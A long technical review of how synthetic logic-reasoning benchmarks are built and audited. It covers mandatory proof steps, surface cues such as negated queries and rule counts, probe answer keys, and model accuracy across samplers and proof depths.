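Up to depth four, the planted proofs are about as short as they can be. At depth five, about half of the problems have a real shortcut. The number of mandatory steps grows much more slowly than the stated depth throughout, because deeper problems have more alternative proofs. Across all depths, 40 percent of the problems have no mandatory step. In about half of these, the same premises combine in several ways. The rest can be proved in at most one step, and some already include the query as a premise.

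The results for FLD×2 hardly change under the dataset's own basic and derived rules. If those rules also include contraposition, which turns "if *p* then *q*" into "if not *q* then not *p*", the average at depth five falls further, from 2.08 to 1.37. However, the audit leaves out the FLD×2 problems that its rules can't prove, including those whose proofs temporarily assume something to show what would follow. The omitted problems make up 16 percent of the dataset and 35 percent at depth five, so the 2.08 average describes only the other 65 percent of the deepest problems.

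For ZebraLogic, the grid puzzles from the section on leaks, the audit covered individual cells, such as who lives in the second house. Most cells have no mandatory step, usually because a solver can reach them in several ways from the same clues. Only 6 percent have a second minimal set of clues. This result again depends on the rules, which work forward from the clues without trying out cases. A reasoner that also tries cases would find even fewer steps mandatory. A model can therefore fill in a cell correctly while ignoring most of the puzzle. Scoring complete grids is a better test, because the full solution requires every clue.

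The result for ProverQA doesn't depend on any inference rules. Each problem comes with a chain of reasoning that cites certain premises, and Juran and colleagues used a solver to check whether fewer premises would have been enough. Fewer were enough in 8 percent of the easy problems, 30 percent of the medium ones and 54 percent of the hard ones. The stated difficulty is therefore least reliable for the hard problems, which are supposed to need six to nine steps. Using fewer premises doesn't always make a proof shorter, but it does mean that a model can ignore some sentences the test builder considered essential.

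Over-determination can also be deliberate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 900 problems for *LogicGraph*, each with 2 to 19 minimal premise sets, to test whether models can find more than one proof. In their introductory example, Emma may enter a vault because she knows the PIN, because of her fingerprint or because she has an escort. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the lists of premise sets are complete for every problem they could check, including all those with up to seven sets. No problem with eight or more sets has a premise that all its proofs use.

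### Building problems in which every step is mandatory

The simplest remedy is to generate problems as before, run the removal test on each one and discard those with avoidable steps. This works for short proofs but discards most problems with long ones. Only 5 percent of the 30-step problems in propositional logic (the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if") passed the test.

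Juran and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm called ProofPlant, which avoids known shortcuts while it builds the proof. The tester specifies a label, the kinds of step or the shape of the proof, and the distractors. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Build a proof backward from the query, one rule at a time. Before placing a rule, check whether it would complete a pattern on a list of known shortcuts, and choose another rule if it would.
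2. Fill in the names and properties, and add the distractors.
3. Compute the label with a solver.
4. Run the removal test on every planned step and compare the shape of the proof with the request. If both are right, output the problem with a certificate that lists the proof and its mandatory steps.
5. Otherwise, find the part of the proof that the shortcut bypasses, turn it into a general pattern, add that to the list and start again.

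The list stays short because the same shortcuts keep coming up. For propositional logic it starts with six patterns. One of them, a modus ponens step whose fact comes from another modus ponens step, caused the 42 proofs. The list only saves time. The fourth step provides the guarantee by checking the finished problem with its distractors. A separate program that shares no code with the generator can then check the certificate.

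One of the resulting problems has five premises, and the query is "Kenji is calm":

- Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then Tara not drinking tea would mean that Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired.

Grace isn't busy, so Tara doesn't drink tea. Jonas studies law, so the last premise reduces to "If Tara doesn't drink tea then Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired". Together these show that Nora is unhappy and Bob is tired, and therefore that Nora is unhappy. So Kenji is calm. The proof has five steps and a depth of four, and the generator's rules require all five steps.

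Even here, whether a step is needed depends on which rules are allowed. The first step uses modus tollens, which concludes "not *p*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*". A reasoner with contraposition could avoid this step by rewriting the third premise as "If Grace is not busy then Tara doesn't drink tea" and applying modus ponens.

Juran and colleagues compared ProofPlant with simpler methods in both propositional logic and monadic logic, which adds general statements about properties, such as "all tall people are loud". The first column of results gives the share of ordinary generated problems that pass the removal test. The other columns give the share of requests that a backward generator fulfilled within 8 or 64 tries.

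| Logic and number of steps | Generate and filter | Backward, no list, 8 tries | Backward, no list, 64 tries | ProofPlant, 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional, 8 | 52% | 100% | not run | 100% |
| Propositional, 30 | 5% | 56% | 98% | 100% |
| Monadic, 8 | 50% | 99% | not run | 99.5% |
| Monadic, 30 | 15% | 67% | 99% | 99% |

ProofPlant is clearly the most reliable method, and it still fulfilled 99 to 100 percent of requests for 60 steps. But the practical gain is smaller than the percentages suggest, because generating a problem takes so little time. Filtering takes 0.27 seconds for each propositional problem with 30 mandatory steps and ProofPlant takes 0.058 seconds, so a test of 10,000 such problems would take 45 minutes instead of ten. A tester who already has a generator and a solver could add the removal test and let the program run longer. ProofPlant is more useful for tests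 that need particular proof shapes, which may rarely pass the filter.

Both methods also restrict what a test can contain. If the rules include hypothetical syllogism, a plain chain of modus ponens can't have mandatory steps, so neither method will produce such a chain. A tester who wants these chains has to leave hypothetical syllogism out of the rules, and then the certificate can't exclude the 42 routes described above. As with ProverGen, the guarantee covers only the formulas, not their English wording.

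### Accuracy by number of mandatory steps

Juran and colleagues tested three models with downloadable weights on 600 constructed problems in monadic logic, with 1 to 20 mandatory steps. The table covers the 407 problems in which the premises prove or disprove the query. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at two settings for how much it reasons before answering.

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
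|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| Number of problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score shows that the problems are solvable as written but too easy for the strongest models. Testing those models would require longer proofs. Whenever gpt-oss-120b made an error, it answered "unknown" and reported a missing premise. In every case that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, that premise was in the text. The models in the ProloNg experiment made a similar mistake on deep problems. Accuracy on problems whose correct answer is "unknown" was 97 to 99 percent, so an average over all labels would hide much of the failure.

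Text length doesn't fully explain the decline, although longer proofs usually come with longer texts. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 58 percent on those with up to seven mandatory steps to 17 percent on those with 13 or more. In a statistical model that included both the number of premises and the number of mandatory steps, the two had effects of about the same size.

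It is less clear whether the steps being mandatory matters. In these problems every step of the shortest proof is mandatory, so the number of mandatory steps always equals the proof's length, and the decline could simply mean that longer proofs are harder. Separating the two explanations requires proofs of the same length with different shares of mandatory steps, which FLD×2 provides.

Juran and colleagues gave 763 FLD×2 problems to gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For gpt-oss-120b, problems in which every step was mandatory were easier than problems of the same length with alternative routes. This is surprising, because more routes to the answer ought to help. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash they found no effect. A better predictor of errors for both models was whether the planted proof used a general statement, such as "everything tall is loud". gpt-oss-120b solved 44 percent of the problems with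 such a statement and 77 percent of those without. The earlier finding about misleading uses of "some" explains part of this gap. General statements are more common in longer proofs, so a tester who plots accuracy against stated depth in FLD×2 is partly measuring their effect.

The audit therefore shows what a problem requires under certain rules, but it doesn't reliably predict how difficult the problem will be for a model. This may not matter much for a plain accuracy test, which scores only the answer, but it matters more to someone looking inside the model for the steps that led to the answer.

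### The annotated proof as an answer key

Researchers who look for a proof inside a model usually compare what they find with the proof tree annotated in the dataset. If the query has several proofs, the model may use a different one, and a probe can then score badly even though the model reasons correctly.

Hou and colleagues noticed this problem in ProofWriter. One of their examples has the same structure as the three-premise chain above. It contains the fact "Erin is cold", a rule that cold people are rough and a rule that rough people are white. The query is "Erin is white". The annotated proof starts with the fact and applies the rules one after the other, but a model could first merge the rules into "cold people are white" and then apply the result to Erin.

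Hou and colleagues use a probe to predict each sentence's height in the proof tree. In the annotated order, the fact is at the bottom, followed by the rule about cold people and then the rule about rough people. In the other order, the rule about cold people is at the bottom and the fact is at the top, so the height of all three sentences changes. Because they could not tell which order the model used, they kept only problems with a depth of zero or one, about 70 percent of the dataset. This removes the ambiguity, but also every proof in which the model has to build on its own intermediate conclusion.

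They had also removed problems with more than one annotated tree, but that step can't solve the problem with Erin. In the proof format Tafjord and colleagues used for ProofWriter, every derived statement is a fact. "Cold people are white" is a derived rule, so no annotated proof can contain it. A problem with a single annotated tree may therefore still have many proofs for a reasoner that merges rules.

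Some problems in RuleTaker and ProofWriter have more than one correct proof, although Wu and colleagues list both datasets as having one path per problem. *multiPRover* (2021), a paper on generating several proofs at once, reports that up to 13 percent of the samples in the RuleTaker data have multiple correct proofs. Some ProofWriter questions have thousands, which is possible because alternatives multiply. If six intermediate conclusions have four proofs each, there are 4,096 combinations.

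People also prove the same problem in different ways. For *P-FOLIO* (2024), annotators wrote proofs for FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday English. In a pilot study, annotators sometimes wrote different proofs for the same problem, but the final dataset has only one proof for each because writing them takes so long. Juran and colleagues found that 93 percent of the FOLIO problems they checked have a single minimal premise set, so annotators whose proofs differed may often have used the same premises in a different order.

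*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) provides direct evidence that a trained model can merge implications. The researchers trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a network of one-way links, which is the same task as proving a query from a chain of implications if each link is read as an "if … then" statement. To work out how the successful models did it, they changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the output.

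They found that the models work on many points at once. For each point, the model stores the set of other points reachable from it. At every layer, it can merge that set with the set for a point at its edge, so the range can double with each layer. In the five-step chain, the model could combine *a* → *b* with *b* → *c* and *d* → *e* with *e* → *f* in the same layer. These models answered almost every problem correctly, but a probe designed to detect one modus ponens step after another would not match how they compute the answer.

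These were tiny networks trained only on this task, and the analysis used symbols instead of sentences, so large language models may work differently. Large models do have enough layers for the method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a transformer with *k* layers (*k* ≥ 3) can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links ahead, which is five links with five layers and 129 with ten. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that ordinary training finds them.

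The ambiguity can also make a probe look too successful. A probe trained on the annotated heights can learn any consistent relation between the model's internal values and those labels. Suppose a model always merges the rules first and brings in the fact last. The probe could learn to label whatever the model uses last as "bottom of the tree" and score well, even though the model never followed the annotated order.

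Written proofs can be graded without relying on a single answer key. *HOLogicBench* (2026) lists every minimal derivation of each answer and scores a model's reasoning against all of them. Wu and colleagues have a language model translate each written step into logic and a theorem prover check whether it follows, which requires no answer key. They asked models for as many different proofs as possible. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one valid proof for 96 percent of the problems but only about 60 percent of all the valid proofs, so even a strong model tends to use only some of the available routes.

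A probe produces no written steps for a prover to check, so the researcher has to score its output against an answer key. One option is to compare the output with every valid proof and count the best match. But when there are 42 proofs, a random guess will often come close to one of them, so the researcher must score the baseline the same way. Another option is to use only problems with a single minimal proof under a generous set of rules, which excludes plain chains.

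A researcher can also choose a property that doesn't depend on which proof the model follows. In the five-step chain, all 42 proofs use the same six premises, so whether a sentence belongs to the proof has one correct answer, although its height in the tree can vary between proofs. A probe for the sentences that the proof uses therefore has reliable labels if the problem has only one minimal premise set. A solver can confirm that the set is unique without assuming anything about the model's inference rules.

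## Checking whether the answer can be guessed without deduction

ProofWriter did well in the audit of required steps because nearly every step of its proofs is required. But a program can get most of its true-or-false questions right without reading the facts and rules, by answering "false" when the query contains a negation and "true" otherwise. This rule scores 94.5 percent on a sample that Juran and colleagues examined.

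A negation can be a surface cue, a feature that predicts the label without any deduction. New problems from the same sampler will usually contain the same cues, so a tester has to look for them separately.

### Counting rules instead of applying them

A small example shows where such cues come from. Suppose a theory is about three statements, A, B and C, where A is a stated fact and C is the query. Six rules with one condition are possible: A → B, A → C, B → A, B → C, C → A and C → B. The generator picks *k* of them at random. C is provable if the theory contains A → C, or both A → B and B → C.

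With three rules, there are 20 possible theories. Ten of them contain A → C. Of the other ten, three contain both A → B and B → C along with one more rule. C is therefore provable in 13 of the 20. The same count for every *k* gives:

| Rules in the theory (*k*) | Possible theories | Theories that prove C | Chance that C is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
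| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If all six values of *k* are equally common, always answering "provable" is right 68 percent of the time. Answering "provable" only when there are at least three rules is right 82.5 percent of the time, and this requires counting the rules but not reading them.

### One logic, two samplers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that such cues can badly mislead a tester. For the BERT experiment mentioned in the section on novelty, they defined SimpleLogic, a set of problems simpler than RuleTaker. Every statement is about one person, Alice, and there is no negation. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and has at least one fact and at most four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions. The depth ranges from 0 to 6, and the label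 indicates whether the query is provable.

They first proved that BERT is powerful enough for these problems. A BERT model with *n* layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of depth *n* − 2 or less if it has the right weights, which they constructed by hand:

1. The first layer stores each rule as a list of numbers, with places for three conditions and a conclusion. Each place holds a code for the adjective and a truth value. Facts become rules whose conditions are always true.
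2. In each later layer, every condition uses attention to find a rule with a matching conclusion and copies its truth value. The result is at least 0.8 if some rule has established the condition and at most 0.2 otherwise.
3. The layer then updates the rule's conclusion. If the three conditions have values *a*, *b* and *c*, the new value is

*r* = 10 × [max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2.3) − max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2.4)]

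The sum is at least 2.4 if all three conditions hold, which makes *r* 1, and at most 2.2 if any fails, which makes *r* 0. Each layer therefore performs one round of the solver from the Tessa example, and the last layer also outputs whether the query is among the results. The hand-built version of the standard 12-layer BERT solved every problem up to depth ten, so lack of capacity can't explain a failure, but this doesn't show that training can find these weights.

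Drawing problems uniformly from SimpleLogic would be useless, because over 99.99 percent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers. The rule-first sampler chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills in random facts and rules, picks a random query and computes its label. The label-first sampler first marks each adjective true or false and arranges the adjectives in levels. It gives each adjective above the lowest level a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same label as that adjective. Then it adds random distractor rules, except any that would derive a false adjective from true ones. The true adjectives on the lowest level become the facts.

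According to Zhang and colleagues, both samplers can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, so they differ only in how often each problem appears. They generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 per depth, and set some aside for testing. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent at each depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
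| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

The test problems were separate from the training problems in all four rows, so a tester who had used only fresh problems from the training sampler would have concluded that BERT could reason. BERT fails in both directions, so the cause can't be that one sampler's problems are harder. In the third row, accuracy rose from 53.0 percent at depth two to 69.2 percent at depth six, whereas a model that ran out of reasoning steps would get worse as depth increased.

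Training BERT on a wider mix of problems, drawn from both samplers, only taught it to handle that mix. Its accuracy was at least 95.6 percent at every depth on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then changed the label-first sampler slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, and the same model's accuracy fell to 80.3 percent at depth three and 55.2 percent at depth six.

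### Balancing the number of rules

Rule-first problems have the same cue as the example with A, B and C. The share that are provable is 49.9 percent for problems with 38 rules and 92.7 percent for those with 80. To see whether BERT used this cue, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until provable and unprovable ones were equally common at every number of rules up to 80.

Balancing requires generating many extra problems. If a share *p* of the problems with a given number of rules is provable, and *p* is above one half, only a fraction 2(1 − *p*) of them can be kept. To keep that number of rules as common as before, the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − *p*)) times as many problems, which is about seven times as many at 80 rules. In the small example, it is 3.75 times as many at four rules, and balancing is impossible at five or six rules because every theory proves C. Zhang and colleagues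 generated 5.6 million problems, ten times the final number. They stopped at 80 rules because balancing up to 110 would have required generating more than 100 times the final number.

They then trained BERT on the balanced data. These are the accuracies at depth six, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on rule-first | Tested on balanced rule-first | Tested on label-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
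| Balanced rule-first | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points when the number of rules no longer helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to its use of this cue. But the model trained on balanced data also lost 2.6 points, so the balanced problems are probably a little harder for other reasons. That leaves about 4.6 points as good evidence that BERT used the cue. The gain of nearly 11 points on label-first problems also suggests that the cue had kept BERT from learning a more general method. But the model trained on balanced data still scored only 68.1 percent, so it was far from having learned such a method.

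### Whether the cues can all be removed

Zhang and colleagues argue that such cues are inherent in logical reasoning. In SimpleLogic, adding a fact or rule never invalidates a proof, so a query is more likely to be provable when the theory is larger. Longer rules make a query less likely to be provable because more conditions must hold before they apply. This reasoning doesn't depend on a particular sampler, so they expect the cues in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them.

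They also argue that there are too many cues to remove, because combinations of features predict the label better than any one alone. In the rule-first data, 90.8 percent of problems with 15 facts are provable. This rises to 97.5 percent if the facts and rules also average between 2.65 and 2.75 adjectives in length, and to 99.1 percent if there are also exactly 58 rules. Balancing these three groups would take at least 5.5, 20 and 55.6 times as many problems, respectively.

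The argument is right about the logic, but it also assumes that the sampler makes larger theories that are like smaller ones with random additions. In the example with A, B and C, a generator could toss a coin to decide whether C should be provable and then draw *k* rules that produce that result. For one to four rules, the number of rules would then not help in guessing whether C is provable. The argument also depends on the kind of logic. Under negation as failure, a new fact can undo a conclusion. In an open-world test with negation, more rules make both "true" and "false" more likely, so the number of rules mainly helps to rule out "unknown".

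Measurements from both samplers support a weaker version of the claim. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, calculated how strongly various features correlate with the label, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Feature | Rule-first | Label-first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
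| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| How often the query's adjective appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| Number of rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The number of rules predicts the label in the same direction in both samplers, as Zhang and colleagues predicted, but the number of facts does not. The best cue in the rule-first data barely helps predict the label in the label-first data. This helps explain why BERT failed on the other sampler, since a pattern learned from one set of frequencies can be useless or misleading in another. Random sampling tends to create cues, but their strength and often their direction depend on the sampler.

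The computing time needed to remove these cues also depends on the method. Discarding problems is wasteful, but a generator can instead build a matching problem with the opposite label. Vompa and Tammet make a provable query unprovable by deleting facts or rules, usually replacing each with a similar one that doesn't restore the proof. To make an unprovable query provable, they add the missing rule and delete another with the same conclusion. Adding these counterparts to the rule-first data reduced the strongest of ten measured correlations from 0.49 to 0.13. Producing enough problems for a full training run took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed 20 hours on 40 cores to balance a single cue by discarding problems.

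ProloNg goes further by pairing each program with a provable and an unprovable query, so no feature of the program alone can predict the label, even one nobody has thought of. Cues that connect the query to the text, such as how often the query's adjective appears, can still predict it, and these were the strongest cues in the rule-first data.

So the practical limit is less severe than Zhang and colleagues suggest, although testers can't be sure they have found every cue. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues similarly that, in language datasets generally, too little balancing leaves cues behind and too much discards useful information. Losing information matters less in a deduction test, because the theory determines the answer. But heavy balancing changes which problems are in the test and how hard they are.

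### The negated queries in ProofWriter

The negation cue in ProofWriter is unrelated to the size of the theory. In the sample that Juran and colleagues examined, 96 percent of the false queries contain a negation, but only 7 percent of the true ones do. Answering "false" when a query contains a negation and "true" otherwise is therefore right for 96 percent of the false queries and 93 percent of the true ones, an average of 94.5 percent.

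The likely cause is that RuleTaker creates false queries by negating provable statements, most of which are positive, and ProofWriter inherited this method. In the closed-world version, the unprovable queries should have the opposite pattern, since the negation of an unprovable statement counts as true. The cue may roughly cancel out there, but it reappears when a tester keeps only the queries that the theory proves or disproves.

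The first section's problem about Anne and Bob shows how to keep the word "not" from giving away the answer. "Anne is smart" is true and "Anne is not smart" is false. Rule 3 also proves that Bob is not quiet, so "Bob is not quiet" is true and "Bob is quiet" is false. If all four kinds of query are equally common, "not" appears as often in true queries as in false ones. The generator only needs enough rules with negative conclusions.

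Juran and colleagues accidentally introduced the same cue into their own data when they selected deep proofs. To test whether problems with more mandatory steps make better training data, they generated problems with planted depths of five to nine and trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two selections of them. Problems in the first selection had at most three mandatory steps, while in the second nearly every step was mandatory. The second selection seemed to work better, by 11 points on QMLTP, a set of modal logic problems, and by 3 points on FLD×2.

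But the deep proofs more often disproved a negated query. Among the deep problems, negation was 34 points more common in false queries than in true ones, compared with 13 points among the others. On QMLTP, the model trained on deep proofs did 19 points better where guessing the label from negation would be right and 15 points worse where it would be wrong. Juran and colleagues then rebuilt both selections so that half the queries of each label and depth were negated. Over fourteen training runs, they found no clear difference on any test.

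Any filter can have this effect, including one meant to improve the data. Vompa and Tammet found another example in the rule-first data. The usual way to balance that data by depth is to measure the depth of unprovable problems by searching backward from the query. But when the reasoning runs forward from the facts, most of those problems run out of new conclusions early, so a problem with few rounds of conclusions is probably unprovable. A tester should therefore look for cues after the last filter, in the set of problems the model will be given.

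### Checking a generator for cues

A tester can do this in five steps:

1. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the query alone.
2. Train another on counts, such as the numbers of facts, rules and negations, the length of the text, and how often the query's words appear in it.
3. Change the generator to remove any cue that these classifiers find, and repeat both checks on new problems.
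4. Split the tested model's score into problems where a known cue gives the right answer and problems where it gives the wrong one.
5. Repeat the test with a second sampler for the same logic.

Both classifiers should do no better than guessing on problems they haven't trained on. With 1,000 such problems and two equally common labels, accuracy above about 53 percent is worth investigating. The classifier for counts should be able to combine them, because combinations can be much more informative than single counts. Running it separately at each depth also helps, because a cue may be stronger at one depth than in the data as a whole.

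The query-only check can reveal flaws in the logic as well as in the wording. Juran and colleagues found that a classifier based on the words of the query scored 48 percent on three-label problems, where guessing scores 33 percent. Their inference rules couldn't disprove a general statement such as "everything tall is loud", so the form of the query partly revealed the answer. Adding two rules lowered the score to 39 percent. Datasets written by people have the same weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites a score of about 67 percent for query-only models on SNLI, a well-known three-label inference dataset.

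The same paper compares ways to repair a dataset and favors discarding examples over rewriting them, because someone would have to check the labels of the rewritten ones. This objection mostly disappears for generated deduction problems, since a solver can recompute the label almost immediately. *RobustLR* (2022) uses negation to control the balance of true and false queries within each theory, and discards only theories whose share of "unknown" is too uneven. In ScaleLogic, the multiple-choice generator from an earlier section, Wang and colleagues prevent several cues by using new random words in each problem, randomizing the changes to negation, and shuffling the premises and answers. A tester would still want to run the classifiers, for instance to check whether deleting a premise leaves the wrong answers with fewer sentences.

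Repairs can also introduce new cues. If provable problems come from one procedure and unprovable ones from another, a model may learn to recognize the procedure. Juran and colleagues made this mistake in an early experiment, and the resulting model scored 32 percent on FLD×2. With unprovable problems in the same style as the provable ones, it scored 60 percent.

Scoring a model separately on questions where a cue gives the right answer and questions where it gives the wrong one shows whether the model relies on that cue. In the ProofWriter sample of 400 questions, negation gives the right answer for 378 and the wrong one for 22. A model that uses only negation would get all 378 right and all 22 wrong, while a model that reasons should do about equally well on both groups.

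Splitting the questions can reverse a comparison between training sets. Qwen3-0.6B scored 94 percent on ProofWriter after training on problems in the style of FLD×2, and 86 percent after training on Juran and colleagues' mixture. But on the 22 questions where negation misleads, it scored 17 points higher with the mixture. With so few questions, each answer changes the score by about 4.5 points, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 3 points lower with the mixture. A new test set should have the same number of questions in each group.

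A second sampler can expose cues that nobody has thought to measure, but its problems may also be harder. Zhang and colleagues could rule out greater difficulty because a model trained on the second sampler's problems did well on them. If the tester can't train the model, the next best option is to match the two sets of problems on depth, number of rule applications and text length.

### What deeper networks repaired

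Vompa and Tammet returned to the two samplers in 2026 to see whether a better-trained network would still fail. They trained small transformers on rule-first problems only, with up to 30 adjectives and a depth of up to six. Their training differed from the usual method in three ways:

- The data included the pairs of similar problems with opposite labels.
- The network could relate every part of the problem to every other part, whereas most language models can only look back at earlier words.
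- The network learned both to answer directly and to write out a derivation.

The table gives the accuracy of direct answers, in percent. LP* is Vompa and Tammet's version of the altered label-first sampler, with more circular dependencies between rules.

| Network | Rule-first, depth 0–6 | LP*, depth 0–6 | Label-first, depth 0–6 | Label-first, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, none of the changes | 87.9 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
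| 8 layers, all three changes | 98.4 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| 16 layers, all three changes | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 60.3 |
| 32 layers, all three changes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| 128 layers, all three changes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| 32 layers, no derivations in training | 82.7 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 51.4 |

The cross-sampler failure can be avoided, because the deepest network solved nearly every problem from samplers it had never seen, as long as the problems were of depths it had trained on. More layers alone didn't achieve this. Without derivations in the training data, the 32-layer network did worse on label-first problems than an 8-layer network trained the same way (61.6 against 65.6 percent).

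Surprisingly, an 8-layer network trained on the paired data, but without the other two changes, scored only 55.7 percent on new rule-first problems, compared with 87.9 percent when trained without the pairs. It barely learned anything once the cues were weaker, which suggests that much of the original score came from them. The weaker cues don't fully explain the drop, though, because letting the network look at the whole problem at once brought the score back up to 83.3 percent.

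The remaining failures are mostly on problems deeper or larger than those in training. On label-first problems with up to 60 adjectives and depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer network got 78.0 percent right when it answered directly and 83.0 percent when it wrote out the derivation first. Results beyond the trained depth are also erratic. On label-first problems with up to 30 adjectives, for example, a 96-layer network scored 77.8 percent, lower than a 64-layer network's 81.8 percent.

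These networks had advantages over BERT. Their input was symbols instead of English, with tags that marked each symbol as a fact, condition, conclusion or query. Their training data also contained derivations, while BERT was trained with only labels. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a method that works across these samplers, but it doesn't show that a language model will learn one by training on questions and answers.

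Vompa and Tammet also looked for traces of that method inside the networks. To answer, a network compares its final internal values with one pattern for "provable" and another for "unprovable". They rotated the values from earlier layers to line up with those of the last layer, then made the same comparison for every symbol in the problem, not just the query. This kind of probe isn't trained on labels, so it can't score well by memorizing them.

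In deeper networks, the probe was better at telling which intermediate statements were provable. This is consistent with working forward from the facts, but other results suggest a mixture of methods. When rules had only one condition, the 8-layer network settled on its answer after about log₂ *d* layers for a problem of depth *d*, or three layers at depth six. That is too few layers for one step per layer, but it is consistent with the merging of rules described in the previous section. When rules had three conditions, the network needed about as many layers as steps.

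As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses the information. One variant, which applied a single layer eight times, may also have relied on shortcuts. On rule-first problems of depth six, its answer settled before the sixth pass, while on label-first problems it took at least six passes. Vompa and Tammet interpret the early answers as shortcuts on the familiar sampler. Merging rules could also explain them, so a tester would need to compare problems with and without the cue to tell which explanation is right.

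### Models that never trained on the generator

BERT could learn one sampler's statistical patterns from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A general language model that has never seen the generator's output can't have learned those patterns, so the 2022 result is no reason to expect such a model to fail on a second sampler.

The available tests mostly support this. Vompa and Tammet gave rule-first and label-first problems to open models with about 30 billion parameters, with one worked example in the prompt. Qwen3 30B scored above 90 percent on both types when it wrote out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, the models were at chance on label-first problems from depth two onward and below 70 percent on rule-first problems beyond depth two. Rule-first problems may be easier to answer directly, or the models may have already learned shortcuts that work on them, such as answering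 "provable" when the query's adjective appears often.

Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, tested models on two sets of SimpleLogic-style problems with depths of up to 11. One set used English words, and the other used strings of random characters. They also fine-tuned smaller models on 40,000 problems with English words and depths of up to seven.

| Model | English words, % correct | Random characters, % correct |
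|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not fine-tuned | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, not fine-tuned | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 64 | 65 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 71 | 61 |
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 74 | 55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 73 | 53 |

GPT-5 scored perfectly, so it made no errors that cues could explain, and stronger models have appeared since. The drops in the other models' scores must have a different cause from the failure across samplers, because replacing the words doesn't change the number of facts or rules. Three of the scores are close to 65 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would score by always giving the same answer. Roy and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, some of the smaller models gave the same label almost every time.

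A model can also learn a cue from other training. Juran and colleagues balanced negation in their FLD×2-style training data and retrained Qwen3-0.6B. Its ProofWriter score (93.0 percent instead of 93.5) and the gap between questions where negation helps and questions where it misleads hardly changed, so the imbalance in the fine-tuning data wasn't the cause of the gap. The model may have learned in pretraining that negated statements are often false. If a new generator's false queries were mostly negated, that habit would raise the model's score even if it had never seen one of the generator's problems.

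## When models have trained on the generator's own output

If a generator is public, model developers can use it to produce training data. A model trained on that data will already have seen the test problems' wording, kinds of proof and statistical patterns, even though the problems themselves are new. Removing surface cues from the generator and using a new random seed does not rule this out.

### Public generators as training data

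Some generators exist mainly to train models. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 generators for logic, algebra, games and other subjects, intended for both training and evaluation. Each generator comes with a program that scores answers, so developers can use it directly for reinforcement learning. *SynLogic* (2025) does the same for 35 logic tasks, including Sudoku and grid puzzles like those in ZebraLogic.

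Several developers have reported training models on generated problems. MiniMax used the SynLogic framework to make about 53,000 problems from 41 logic tasks for the model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Prime Intellect adapted 11,600 SynLogic problems for *INTELLECT-3* (2025). JetBrains reports in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) that Reasoning Gym supplied 35,000 prompts, about 13 percent of the data for each of two reinforcement learning runs.

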